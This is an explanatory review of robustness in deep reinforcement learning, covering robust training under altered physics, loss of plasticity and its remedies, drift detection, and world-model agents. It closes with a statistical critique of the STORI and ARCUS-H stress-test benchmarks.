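Zouitine and colleagues compared five training methods, all built on TD3 and run with ten seeds. Plain TD3 trained only with normal physics. Domain randomisation drew new masses and friction for each episode. RARL trained against an opponent that pushes the robot, and the noisy adversary of Tessler and colleagues interfered with the robot's actions. The fifth method, M2TD3, trains a critic that takes the physical parameters as an extra input. An adversary searches for the parameters with the lowest estimated return, and the policy then improves under them. The raw scores in *RRLS* show how much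 the choice between worst case and average matters. Each cell below gives the worst return, followed by the average.

| Training | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −124 / 2,600 | −546 / 2,351 | 69 / 733 | 114 / 2,965 |
| Domain randomisation | 20 / 7,501 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 245 / 1,688 | 1,318 / 4,611 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 / 5,577 | 2,032 / 4,001 | 274 / 1,193 | 2,214 / 4,311 |
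| RARL | 960 / 4,650 | −212 / 207 | 170 / 276 | 360 / 2,493 |
| Noisy adversary | −745 / 4,198 | −819 / 1,389 | 6 / 340 | 16 / 1,501 |

Domain randomisation has the best average return on every robot, as expected, since it trains for the average. On Ant, however, its worst return is close to zero. M2TD3's average there is about a quarter lower, but its worst return is 2,323. This trade-off is unnecessary on HalfCheetah, and Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot is so well balanced that preparing for the worst case brings little benefit.

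Training with the noisy adversary gave lower worst-case returns than plain TD3 on all four robots, even though Tessler and colleagues had found that it helped with altered masses. The results probably differ because of the ranges tested. A weak adversary can reproduce the effect of making a robot 10% heavier, but not nine times as heavy. On HalfCheetah, the noisy agent earned 10,990 against its own adversary but averaged 1,389 across the grid of altered physics, so its robustness barely extended beyond the disturbance it trained on.

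The domain randomisation and M2TD3 agents trained on the same ranges that the test covers, so their results apply to changes that an engineer has foreseen. The worst returns also vary a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 824 for TD3 on Ant. Nobody trained a separate agent for each grid point, so a low worst return may partly reflect a body that no policy could move well.

Independent checks would help, but the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes this suite and Robust Gymnasium as young libraries with limited adoption.

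### When the network stops learning

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested whether a PPO agent that keeps learning can adapt to changes in its environment. Every 2 million steps, they abruptly changed the friction between the Ant robot's feet and the floor, so the robot had to relearn how to walk fast. They repeated the experiment 100 times.

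If an agent adapts well, its performance should drop at each change and then recover, producing a sawtooth curve. Standard PPO performed well until the first change and then kept getting worse. This was partly due to Adam, the algorithm that sets the size of each parameter update. With specially tuned Adam settings, PPO did much better but still declined substantially after the first two changes.

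The more surprising experiment kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. PPO's average return rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode, so changing friction can't fully explain the failure. Even in a steady environment, a learning agent keeps changing its behaviour, which changes the data its network learns from.

Dohare and colleagues call the problem loss of plasticity. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, it is a failure to learn new tasks, whether or not the network remembers the old ones. Dohare and colleagues found three symptoms in the failing PPO agents.

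Most of the network's units had become inactive. A common type of unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$. If $z$ is negative for every input the agent encounters, the output is always 0 and small changes to the weights don't affect it. The learning algorithm therefore doesn't adjust those weights, and the unit stays inactive unless its inputs change.

The weights had also grown steadily, and the larger the weights, the less an update of a given size changes their direction. For example, a perpendicular update of size 0.01 turns a weight vector of length 1 by about 0.6 degrees, but turns one of length 10 by only about 0.06 degrees.

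Finally, the units' outputs had become less varied, which Dohare and colleagues measured using the stable rank. If 100 units always rise and fall together, they give the next layer hardly more information than a single unit would. The symptoms appeared together with the collapse, but this doesn't prove that each of them causes it.

In reinforcement learning, a low return may also mean that the agent explores badly. Dohare and colleagues also found loss of plasticity in image recognition, where poor exploration can't be the cause because the network's outputs don't affect the data it receives. They trained each network to tell apart one pair of ImageNet's 1,000 categories after another, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. The tasks didn't get harder over time, but accuracy fell from up to 88% on early tasks to about that of a simple linear model, or worse, by the 2,000th.

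The problem also appears in Atari games. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies DQN and an improved version, Rainbow, as the game they play switches during training. Both performed poorly, which the study attributes to networks that could no longer update their weights effectively. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that loss of plasticity may also explain primacy bias, an older finding that an agent's early training harms its later learning.

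An agent can also fail to recover when its network is healthy, because it no longer earns rewards to learn from. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, encountered this problem in Overcooked, a game in which two characters make and serve soup. They changed only the starting position, for example by leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The agents could have created such positions themselves, but trained agents still earned considerably less reward.

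Further training in the altered kitchens may not work if the agent never delivers any soup there. Wang and Liu therefore first use supervised learning to make the agent act much as it did in the original kitchen, then let it learn from rewards. This improved performance in the altered kitchens and also in the original one. The method requires the old behaviour to remain mostly appropriate after the change, as it does when an onion is misplaced, so it does not suit changes such as crossed wires.

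### Keeping a network able to learn

The simplest remedy for loss of plasticity is L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, each update becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\, g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest. With $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$, a weight that receives no other updates halves in about 6,900 steps. Shrink and Perturb adds small random changes to the weights at every step, which can wake up inactive units and make duplicate units differ again.

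Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation. It trains the network in the ordinary way, but at every step it also gives a tiny share of the least-used units new random weights, similar to their initial ones. If the share is one in 10,000, a layer of 256 units replaces one unit about every 39 steps. Most of the network keeps what it has learned, and there is always a small supply of fresh units.

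On Ant, both L2 regularisation and continual backpropagation largely preserved PPO's ability to adapt to new friction. At constant friction, however, L2 regularisation made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour, because a policy with very small weights gives similar outputs in every situation. Continual backpropagation did better overall, but Dohare and colleagues report it only with a slight L2 penalty, because it was very sensitive to its settings without one.

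Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random component in addition to gradient-based learning. But in their own ImageNet experiment, L2 regularisation, which adds no randomness, let the network keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Randomness therefore doesn't seem strictly necessary, though it may be the more reliable remedy.

Another approach is to change the network's units. The Atari study replaced each output $\max(0, z)$ with a pair, $\max(0, z)$ and $\max(0, -z)$. For $z = -2$, the ordinary unit outputs 0, while the pair outputs 0 and 2. One of the two outputs is always nonzero unless $z$ is exactly 0. This reduced the loss of plasticity, but learning new games still overwrote what the agent had learned about old ones, so the method would be of limited use when earlier conditions return.

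*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) proves that models which are linear in their inputs don't lose plasticity. This shows that a changing stream of data isn't enough to destroy plasticity, and that a network's nonlinear units must contribute to the loss. A linear model can't represent most useful policies, so the paper looks for nonlinear networks that learn in a similar way.

A more drastic option is to reset part or all of the network to random values. This restores plasticity, but the agent performs badly until it has relearned the task. The drop in performance is smaller if the agent can retrain on stored experience, as DQN can, but standard PPO discards its data after a few updates.

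*Continual Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Robot Locomotion* presents a method that keeps the parameters a four-legged robot uses for a learned task and resets the rest before the next task begins. This protects old skills and restores the ability to learn new ones, so it suits recurring change better than a full reset. But the method needs a way to detect when one task ends and another begins, and each task leaves fewer unused parameters.

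The experiments behind these remedies used different tasks and algorithms, so their results don't show which remedy works best. The Ant experiments support L2 regularisation and continual backpropagation for PPO, and the Atari experiments support paired units for DQN and Rainbow. Long series of tasks were still hard for PPO in the 2026 comparison with evolution strategies, although loss of plasticity may not be the reason.

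### Noticing the change

L2 regularisation and continual backpropagation run whether or not the environment has changed. Resetting the network or switching back to a saved policy requires the agent to detect the change first. Drift detection means deciding when recent data differ from older data by more than chance would explain.

Suppose an agent's returns follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and a change in the environment lowers the average to 80. The simplest detector raises an alarm whenever a single return falls below a threshold.

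| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice the change |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 44 episodes | 2 episodes |
| 70 | 741 episodes | 6 episodes |

Suppose each alarm triggers a reset, after which the agent needs 50 episodes to relearn the task and earns only half of its normal return while it does. A false alarm then loses $50 \times 50 = 2{,}500$ points. With a threshold of 80, the next false alarm would usually arrive before the agent had recovered from the last one. The more sensitive detector detects a real change about four episodes sooner, which avoids a loss of roughly 85 points. The sensitive setting makes sense only if an alarm does little harm, for example if it just prompts a person to check the robot, or if a few more episodes with the wrong policy would be dangerous.

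Combining evidence over several episodes works better than judging each one alone, since five returns of 85 in a row are much stronger evidence of a change than a single one. Gradual drift is still hard to detect. If the detector compares each return with the average of the last 100, that average falls along with the returns, and the detector may never flag the drift. Comparing with a fixed period at the start avoids this problem, but the detector also reacts to ordinary improvement.

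The return is also a poor guide to what has changed. PPO's return on Ant collapsed while the friction stayed constant, so a detector that monitors returns would have reported a change in the environment when the fault was in the network. A more direct test is to have the agent predict its next observation and check whether its errors grow. This would detect heavier gravity even if the return were still good. However, a shifted sensor can also increase the errors, and the test won't detect a change in the reward function unless the agent predicts its rewards too.

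## Do agents that learn a model of their environment cope better?

Model-based agents learn a world model that predicts their next observation, and they use its predictions to train a policy or plan ahead. DQN and PPO are model-free, which means they learn from real experience alone.

In principle, a world model should help an agent cope with disturbance. The model could learn that a motor slips one time in ten, and the agent could then practise with simulated slips. But this practice is misleading if the model is inaccurate. Suppose a narrow ledge takes ten steps to cross, with a 10% risk of falling at each step. A model that always predicts the most likely outcome would show the agent crossing safely every time, although it would actually get across only about 35% of the time.

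The main evidence comes from *STORI*, in which Barsainyan and colleagues trained two model-based agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, on modified versions of four Atari games.

### Practising on imagined games

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, which repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays the real game with its current policy and stores what happens.
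2. The world model trains on the stored sequences. It compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues.
3. Starting from stored moments, the world model generates imagined sequences of about 15 steps, and the policy learns from those.

During real play, the policy picks each action directly and doesn't plan ahead.

*STORM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) follows the same scheme but replaces DreamerV3's recurrent network with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Both world models assign probabilities to possible next codes and draw from them at random, so they can represent chance events. Barsainyan and colleagues attribute some of the failures to "deterministic world models", but neither agent's world model is deterministic.

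Each agent trained for 100,000 steps (a little under two hours of play) with three seeds per condition, then played 100 test episodes. The same disturbance was present in training and testing, so *STORI* doesn't show what happens when a policy is trained in normal conditions, frozen and then disturbed. With so little training, a low score may just mean that the agent needed more data.

### Breakout

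The table gives the average score in Breakout, followed by the spread between seeds.

| Disturbance | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.71 ± 41.89 | 24.17 ± 3.55 |
| Random action with probability 0.3 | 8.67 ± 0.30 | 9.20 ± 1.72 |
| Block hits cancelled with probability 0.25 | 13.80 ± 3.26 | 16.44 ± 2.03 |
| Ball mostly hidden after 300 steps | 14.86 ± 1.74 | 20.45 ± 2.92 |
| Ball mostly hidden from the start | 10.65 ± 0.41 | 12.05 ± 0.89 |

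In Breakout, random actions reduce DreamerV3's score by 86% and STORM's by 62%. Barsainyan and colleagues conclude that STORM is more robust in this game. But the two agents end up with nearly the same score, so the difference between the percentage drops comes almost entirely from DreamerV3's higher starting score.

That starting point is very uncertain. Three runs that scored 109, 37 and 37 would give roughly the same average and spread, so one lucky run may account for much of the average. If the spread is a standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about ±104 points. STORM's smaller drop is better established because its undisturbed runs had similar scores.

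Other researchers got much lower scores from DreamerV3 with the same amount of play. Hafner and colleagues report 10 points in the undisturbed game, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues report 31 for DreamerV3 and 16 for STORM. Against a baseline of 10, a score of 8.67 would be a loss of only 13%. *STORI* used a separate reimplementation of DreamerV3, which may explain part of the difference.

More training would probably also help. Hafner and colleagues also trained DreamerV3 with sticky actions on 500 times as much play, and it scored 384 in Breakout. Sticky actions are a milder disturbance than random ones, but the result shows that a model-based agent can score far more than 9 points despite an unreliable controller.

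In the version with cancelled hits, a ball that hits a block has a 25% chance of bouncing back without destroying it or earning points, so an agent that hit as many blocks as before would lose about a quarter of its score. STORM would then score about 18 points. It got 16.44, so the disturbance may hardly have affected how well it played. DreamerV3 would score about 46 points but got only 13.80. The paper's text reports performance under this disturbance as 15% of the undisturbed score, but the paper's scores work out to 23% for DreamerV3 and 68% for STORM. DreamerV3's figure for random actions is 14%, so the two conditions may be mixed up in the text.

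Both agents did better in the "concept drift" condition, where the ball disappears after 300 steps, than when it was hidden from the start. Barsainyan and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of adaptation. A simpler explanation is that the agents could score normally for the first 300 steps.

### Why Boxing is more forgiving

In Boxing, two boxers score points by landing punches. Barsainyan and colleagues give two reasons why randomly replacing actions should do less harm in Boxing than in Breakout. Many of Boxing's 18 actions have similar effects, so a replacement often does little harm, and a boxer who steps the wrong way can retreat and try again. In Breakout, a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses a life.

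Both reasons are plausible, but the scores support them for only one agent. The table shows what share of its undisturbed score each agent kept.

| Disturbance | DreamerV3, Breakout | DreamerV3, Boxing | STORM, Breakout | STORM, Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 14% | 47% | 38% | 34% |
| Random events | 23% | 51% | 68% | 63% |
| "Concept drift" | 24% | 50% | 85% | 26% |

STORM retained slightly less of its performance in Boxing than in Breakout under random actions, and far less under concept drift. DreamerV3's apparent advantage in Boxing depends on its unusually high baseline in Breakout.

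Only the first row compares similar disturbances. The random event in Boxing swaps the colours of the two boxers six or seven times per round, so the agent has to work out which boxer it controls. The game itself works as before, so this is an observation shift. The drift condition hides the opponent 70% of the time after step 300.

Because the switch comes at the same step in every training episode, an agent can learn to anticipate it. One of the three DreamerV3 runs learned to score as much as possible before the opponent began to disappear. That is a good strategy for this test, but it wouldn't help if the change came at an unknown time.

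### Testing the world models directly

An agent can score well with a poor world model, so Barsainyan and colleagues also examined the model's predictions. They used BankHeist, a game in which the player drives a getaway car through cities and robs banks. In the modified version, the car jumps to another city with probability 0.001.

Barsainyan and colleagues repeated a single action for 1,000 steps in both versions of the game and compared the variance of the game's states with the variance of the world model's predictions. The jumps raised the game's variance by about 299 in the DreamerV3 test and 324 in the STORM test, but the predicted variance rose by only 0.00465 and 0.01216. They conclude that both models dramatically underestimate randomness, and they put the error at "300×".

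The 300 is a difference between two variances, not a ratio. The game's increase in variance is about 64,000 times the increase DreamerV3 predicted, which is close to $255^2 = 65{,}025$, so the two may be in different units. Atari images store brightness as a number from 0 to 255, but neural networks usually rescale it to between 0 and 1, which divides every variance by $255^2$. The same rescaling would turn the game's increase of 299 into 0.00460, almost exactly what DreamerV3 predicted. STORM's prediction of 0.01216 would be too high, compared with 0.00498 for the game. The paper reports the variances without units, so this explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the models did not underestimate the increase.

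Even if the units match, the test has another weakness, because the variance over a whole run doesn't show how uncertain the model should be at each step. Suppose the car jumps once, halfway through the run. The screens before and after the jump differ, so the variance over the run is large. But a jump is very unlikely at any single step, so a well-calibrated model should be almost certain that the car will stay in the same city. If the probability of a jump is 0.001 per step, there is also a 37% chance that a run of 1,000 steps contains no jump. A better test would return the game to the same state many times and compare the spread of the outcomes that follow with the spread the model predicts.

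For drift, they measured the difference between the code the world model predicted for the next image and the code it computed after receiving that image. When BankHeist switched to hiding its city blocks, this prediction loss rose from 5.4 to about 37 for DreamerV3 (about sevenfold) and from 4.5 to about 23 for STORM (about fivefold).

Much of this rise may be unavoidable, because the modified game hides the blocks at random in 75% of frames. Even a model that knows these odds can't predict which frames will show the blocks. Guessing one such event costs an average of

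$$-0.75\ln 0.75 - 0.25 \ln 0.25 \approx 0.56$$

in the usual unit of this loss. Both models also divide the code into 32 parts and predict each part separately. If hiding the blocks changes every part, the model pays this cost 32 times, or about 18 in total. That would account for all of STORM's increase and more than half of DreamerV3's. The sevenfold and fivefold figures therefore don't show that the models had become outdated. It's also unclear whether the tested models had trained on the alternating version or only on the normal game.

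A lasting change in the rules would better test how an outdated model affects an agent. DreamerV3 trains mostly on experience sampled evenly from its memory, so if the rules changed after 100,000 steps, only about 9% of the stored experience would reflect the new rules 10,000 steps later. DreamerV3 partly compensates by putting its newest experience into each training batch first.

In a third test, Barsainyan and colleagues checked whether the models predicted worse when the city blocks were hidden at the start. Across six cases, DreamerV3's average error was 1.15 higher with hidden blocks, and they conclude that the model relies heavily on a clear first view. But the difference was 6.02 in one case and averaged only 0.17 in the other five. STORM's error was 3.32 lower on average with hidden blocks.

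### Avoiding the disturbance

BankHeist also has the strangest scores in the benchmark.

| Disturbance | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 562 ± 321 | 1,016 ± 148 |
| Random action with probability 0.3 | 198 ± 21 | 128 ± 31 |
| Random jumps to another city | 664 ± 588 | 468 ± 508 |
| City blocks hidden in alternating periods | 683 ± 477 | 268 ± 296 |
| City blocks hidden in 75% of frames | 850 ± 514 | 43 ± 23 |

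When the city blocks were hidden throughout, DreamerV3's average score was about 50% higher than in the normal game, while STORM's fell by 96%. Judging by scores alone, DreamerV3 looks very robust.

DreamerV3's behaviour suggests otherwise. It stayed near the city gates, robbing the banks close by and driving from one city to the next, so it rarely had to find its way through streets it couldn't see. STORM explored the cities more widely and was exposed to the full disturbance.

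Random actions affect the car wherever it is, so staying near the gates doesn't help. DreamerV3's score fell by 65% under that disturbance, which fits the explanation. However, scores vary too much between seeds to be sure that hiding the blocks raised DreamerV3's score. DreamerV3 may also have used the same route in the normal game, in which case its policy happened to suit the test and the disturbance didn't teach it to stay near the gates.

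Avoiding trouble can be sensible. For example, it makes sense for a delivery robot to take a dry road instead of an icy one when there is one. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the robot can drive on ice.

A tester can separate the two abilities by recording how often the disturbance affects the agent. Suppose one agent spends 5% of its time in disturbed areas and earns nothing there, while another spends all its time there and loses 20% of its reward. The first keeps 95% of its return and the second only 80%, although the second copes far better with the disturbance. Starting some test episodes inside the disturbed area would reveal this difference.

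A disturbance can create new ways to score. In Gopher, a farmer protects carrots by filling in a gopher's holes. The modified game sometimes leaves a hole open and cancels the reward for filling it. DreamerV3 averaged 11,334 points in the modified game and 3,235 in the normal one. Barsainyan and colleagues attribute the higher score to the agent exploiting a quirk of the modification. The spread was 14,761, so a single run probably produced most of the increase. For example, one run of 28,400 and two of 2,800 would give about the same average and spread.

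### Comparisons with model-free agents

*STORI* can't show whether world models make agents more robust, because it includes no model-free agents for comparison. Barsainyan and colleagues left them out because they need much more computation to give meaningful results. Scores from Hafner and colleagues support this. After the same short training on 26 undisturbed Atari games, PPO averaged 11% of the human score and DreamerV3 averaged 125%, so PPO would have had little performance to lose when the games were disturbed.

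Hafner and colleagues make a more direct comparison on BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks. Five of them, including CartPole, have an ordinary version and a version with random noise added to the reward. With noise, DreamerV3's average score on these five falls from 0.88 to 0.68, while DQN's falls from 0.90 to 0.68. The world model brought no clear benefit. But the noise doesn't change how the environment responds to actions, so these tasks don't test the main reason to expect a world model to help.

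### New rules, new images and real flight

Later studies test world models under conditions missing from their training. *Tape* (2026) tests agents on new rules in cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. For a model in the style of DreamerV3, the error in predicting one step was 0.15 under new rules, compared with 0.12 under familiar ones. Small errors build up when the model predicts from its own predictions, and after 16 steps the error was about four times as large. The agent succeeded in about 3.6% of attempts, while a planner that knew the true rules succeeded in 18.7%. The planner's low score shows that the task is hard even with a perfect model, but the gap is consistent with accumulated prediction errors causing much of the agent's shortfall.

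Larger prediction errors don't always mean worse behaviour. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), agents used world models to plan how to push a T-shaped block into position. Prediction errors grew as conditions moved further from the training data, but the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A model can mispredict the background but still predict the block well, or ruin a plan with one small error at the moment of contact. Similarly, DreamerV3's prediction loss in BankHeist rose sevenfold after the switch, but its average score was no lower than in the normal game.

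The same study found that most of the models failed much more often after mild changes to the images. These are observation shifts, so we can infer little from them about how the models would cope with new physics, but they show how easily unfamiliar images can disrupt planning.

In *Flying on Imagination* (2026), policies trained with DreamerV3-style models in several types of simulated environment also worked on a real quadrotor drone in a limited set of indoor tests. The drone could fly without sensor readings by using the model's predicted position and depth images. Errors accumulated the longer it flew this way, so the paper recommends regular sensor readings to correct the model on longer flights.

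## Does average return predict how a trained policy behaves under stress?

People choosing between trained policies usually know their average returns in nominal conditions, and they would have little reason to run a stress test if the policy with the highest return also coped best with disturbances. In *ARCUS-H*, Karim Zinebi tried to check whether it does across many tasks and algorithms. The first release, in March 2026, and a much larger second one in April both conclude that nominal return predicts very little about stability under stress. That may be true, but the first release's headline figure comes from a disturbance that can't affect a frozen policy, and the second release doesn't clearly exclude that disturbance.

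### Three phases and a threshold

Each test runs a frozen policy for 120 episodes and applies a disturbance only during the middle 40. The first release has four disturbances.

| Name | What it does | Can it change a frozen policy's actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept drift | Adds an offset to the observation | Yes |
| Resource constraint | Weakens continuous actions, or sometimes replaces a discrete action with a default one | Yes, through the next observation |
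| Trust violation | Mixes continuous actions with each other or with noise, or permutes discrete ones | Yes, through the next observation |
| Valence inversion | Reverses the sign of the reward | No |

The second and third are forms of action corruption, and the first, in spite of its name, is an observation shift.

The last 40 episodes would measure recovery only in an agent that is still learning. A frozen policy learns nothing from the disturbance, and every episode starts afresh. Unless the policy carries memory from one episode to the next, it will behave as it did in the first phase, apart from chance. The last phase can therefore be used to check for false alarms.

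The test rates the policy on five channels and combines the ratings into one stability score. In the first release of *ARCUS-H*, the channels are competence, coherence, continuity, integrity and meaning. The second release keeps competence and renames the others policy consistency, temporal stability, observation reliability and action entropy divergence. Judging by its name, action entropy divergence tracks how much the randomness of the policy's actions changes.

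Zinebi sets a separate threshold for each run from the scores in the undisturbed first phase, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%. A score below the threshold counts as a collapse. Since 5% of 40 episodes is only two, the threshold depends heavily on the few worst scores of the first phase. The false-positive rate was 2.0% in the first release and about 6.1% in the second. Both are small next to collapse rates of 60% or more, so false alarms can't explain the main results.

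A collapse is a score that is unusually low for that policy, which is different from failing the task. If the score is simply the return, consider two policies in undisturbed CartPole, where A always earns between 490 and 500 and B averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100. The collapse threshold would be roughly 490 for A and 135 for B. If a disturbance lowers A to 480 and B to 200, A collapses and B doesn't, although A lost about 3% of its return and B lost a third. Good policies often have very consistent scores, especially in tasks with a maximum score, so this kind of threshold can make them look fragile.

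### The first release

The first release covers seven algorithms and nine environments, with ten seeds each. Six of the environments are small classic-control tasks such as CartPole, two are robots simulated in MuJoCo, and one is the Atari game Pong.

The main result of *ARCUS-H* is a correlation of $r = 0.14$ between a policy's normalised return and its collapse rate under reward inversion. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the points lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The reported p-value is 0.364, so if return and collapse were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 36% of the time. *ARCUS-H* treats this as confirmation that return doesn't capture fragility.

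The lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence that return and collapse are unrelated. The two figures together imply only about 44 pairs of environment and algorithm, so the 95% confidence interval for $r$ is wide, from about −0.16 to 0.42. The data are consistent with no relationship, but also with better agents collapsing noticeably more often.

MuJoCo agents collapsed at rates of 66% to 84%, depending on the disturbance, and classic-control agents at rates of 33% to 69%. According to the abstract, the MuJoCo agents did so despite "higher absolute reward", but that comparison means little because the tasks have different reward scales. HalfCheetah returns can reach 10,000, while CartPole returns are capped at 500.

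### Inverting the reward of a frozen policy

Zinebi announced the *ARCUS-H* benchmark on a forum on 18 March 2026. Two days later, a reviewer there objected that inverting the reward can't change a frozen policy's actions, as in the CartPole example. Zinebi agreed on 21 March that inversion "only affects the logged reward signal" and promised to move it to a separate track for reward corruption.

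What a "collapse" under inversion records follows from arithmetic. A policy with return $R$ has a logged return of $-R$ after the inversion, so its log changes by

$$-R - R = -2R.$$

When $R$ is positive, inverting the reward lowers the logged return, and lowers it more for better policies. A policy with a return of 500 loses 1,000 points, while one with a return of 10 loses only 20. When $R$ is negative, the logged return rises. Mountain Car gives a reward of −1 per step, so a policy that needs 110 steps goes from −110 to +110 and seems to improve. Whether a policy seems to collapse can therefore depend on whether the task's designer used positive or negative rewards. The MuJoCo running robots mostly earn positive returns, while several classic-control tasks give a negative reward per step. If MuJoCo agents did have higher collapse rates under inversion, this may be part of the reason.

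Under reward inversion, a score based only on behaviour would have stayed the same and indicated a collapse in only about 2% of tests, in line with the false-positive rate. If the ranges in the abstract cover all four disturbances, as they appear to, inversion produced a collapse rate of at least 33% in classic control and at least 66% in MuJoCo. The composite score therefore indicated a collapse in a large share of cases where the policy behaved exactly as before.

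The correlation of 0.14 depends entirely on reward inversion, so we should not treat it as evidence about behaviour. The gap between MuJoCo and classic control depends on inversion only partly, because the ranges also include two kinds of action corruption and an observation shift. The announcement also claims that the agents with the highest rewards collapse most severely. This may hold for the other three disturbances, but inversion no longer counts as evidence for it. The abstract's third finding, that each disturbance leaves a distinct pattern across the five channels, still holds in a weaker form, in which inversion's pattern would show which channels use the reward.

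Reward inversion can't change a frozen policy's behaviour, so the test may be more useful as a negative control, a condition in which a sound measure should detect nothing. A developer could run it on each behavioural channel and treat any collapse rate well above the 5% target as a fault in the measure.

### The second release

The second release is far larger, with 12 environments, eight algorithms and eight disturbance schedules. It covers 51 environment-algorithm pairs with ten seeds each, or 979,200 episodes. *ARCUS-H* now reports a correlation of 0.240 between nominal return and stability, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.111 to 0.354.

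The relationship between return and behavior under stress reversed between the two releases. The first release found a positive correlation between return and collapse, meaning that agents with higher returns did slightly worse under stress. In the second, agents with higher returns are slightly more stable. If return and stability are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.24 means that the policy with the higher return is also the more stable one in about 58% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

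Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that a straight-line prediction accounts for, and $0.24^2$ is about 5.8%. The announcement gives this share as 3.7% in one sentence and 5.7% shortly afterwards. The 5.7% figure fits a correlation of 0.239, which rounds to 0.24. The 3.7% figure would imply a correlation of about 0.19 and may be left over from an earlier draft.

Another reason to doubt the correlation's precision is that its 255 observations, five for each of the 51 pairs, may not be independent. The reported p-value of 0.00011 assumes that they are. But a pair's nominal return is the same in all five of its observations, and a policy that copes badly with one disturbance may well cope badly with others. If only the 51 pairs were independent, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.09 and a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.48. The correct p-value probably lies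 between 0.00011 and 0.09, so the evidence for any relationship is weaker than the reported value suggests.

The announcement also states that 87% of policies change rank between the two measures, by an average of 74.4 places. That average must come from the 255 observations rather than the 51 policies, since even reversing a list of 51 moves entries by only about 25 places on average. Two unrelated rankings of 255 entries would differ by about 85 places on average, so the 74.4 reflects the same weak correlation. The 87% is even less informative, because most entries in a long list will change places even when two measures agree closely.

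It is unclear whether reward inversion still contributes to the headline result. Both the announcement and the abstract of the second release list reward corruption among the disturbances, along with faulty sensors and actuators, and neither mentions the separate track. The five observations per pair suggest that only five of the eight schedules went into the correlation, but neither text names them.

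As a rough estimate, suppose inversion is one of the five and return correlates with stability under inversion at −0.14, the first release's figure with the sign reversed. If the schedules have similar averages and spreads, the other four would need an average correlation of about 0.34 to produce 0.24 overall. Return would then account for 11% of the variance instead of 6%. It would still be a poor predictor, so the second release's conclusion doesn't depend on inversion in the way the first release's did.

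### Why does SAC collapse more often than TD3?

Under observation noise, SAC had a collapse rate of 92.5% and TD3 had one of 61.0%, in the same environments and with the same training budget. An earlier pilot with 47 pairs gave 90.2% and 61.1%. The *ARCUS-H* announcement calls the new figures a replication, but the 51 pairs behind them presumably include most of the original 47, so the similar results mainly show that the measurement is repeatable.

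Zinebi's explanation is that SAC's entropy bonus, the reward for keeping its actions random, makes it more sensitive to noisy observations, while TD3 gains some robustness from a technique called target smoothing. When TD3 updates its critic, it adds a little noise $\epsilon$ to the next action:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \mu(s') + \epsilon\big),$$

where $y$ is the value that the critic learns to predict and $\mu$ is the policy. (TD3 has two critics and uses the lower estimate.) An action then gets a high value only if slightly different actions would also do well. This could help against noisy observations, because a small error in the observation usually leads to a small error in the action.

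But the same argument applies to SAC. Its training actions are random, so training also tends to favour actions whose neighbours are nearly as good. The guarantee for maximum-entropy training also links the entropy bonus to greater robustness, but to altered dynamics and rewards, not to noisy observations. Neither technique directly limits how sharply a policy's action changes with its observation. If a policy multiplies a reading by 5, an error of 0.1 in the reading shifts the action by 0.5, whichever algorithm trained it.

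Neither release includes an experiment that isolates the cause. An obvious test is to train SAC with several strengths of the entropy bonus, and TD3 with and without target smoothing, then apply the same noise to all of them. If the entropy bonus is the cause, SAC should collapse less often as the bonus shrinks.

How the tester draws SAC's actions could also affect the results. SAC's network outputs an average and a spread for each motor command, and the tester can either sample from that distribution or always take the average. Sampling wouldn't necessarily raise the collapse rate, because it would also add randomness to the undisturbed phase, which lowers the threshold. The total of 979,200 episodes is exactly twice $51 \times 10 \times 8 \times 120$, and the published command has an option called "both". If this option runs each test with and without sampling, the data for a comparison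 may already exist.

The collapse threshold may also explain the difference. If SAC's undisturbed behaviour is more regular than TD3's, its threshold is stricter and it collapses after a smaller change. The rates don't measure how much return either algorithm lost. The same rates could occur if SAC lost a tenth of its return in nearly every episode while TD3 lost everything in three episodes out of five. In that case, an engineer who picked TD3 for a noisy sensor because of the 61.0% would have chosen the worse policy, so the choice should be based on the returns under noise.

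### Pong and Space Invaders

The second release also compares two Atari agents with the same type of image-processing network. Under observation noise, the collapse rate was 42% for the Pong agent and 13% for the Space Invaders agent. The announcement attributes the gap to what the networks learned. It says that Pong requires tracking only a few objects, while Space Invaders leads to features spread over the whole picture, which noise disrupts less, but it reports no measurement of those features. The collapse threshold could also produce the gap, because it is more lenient when scores vary more. A strong Pong agent wins by nearly the same score every time, while Space Invaders scores vary widely.

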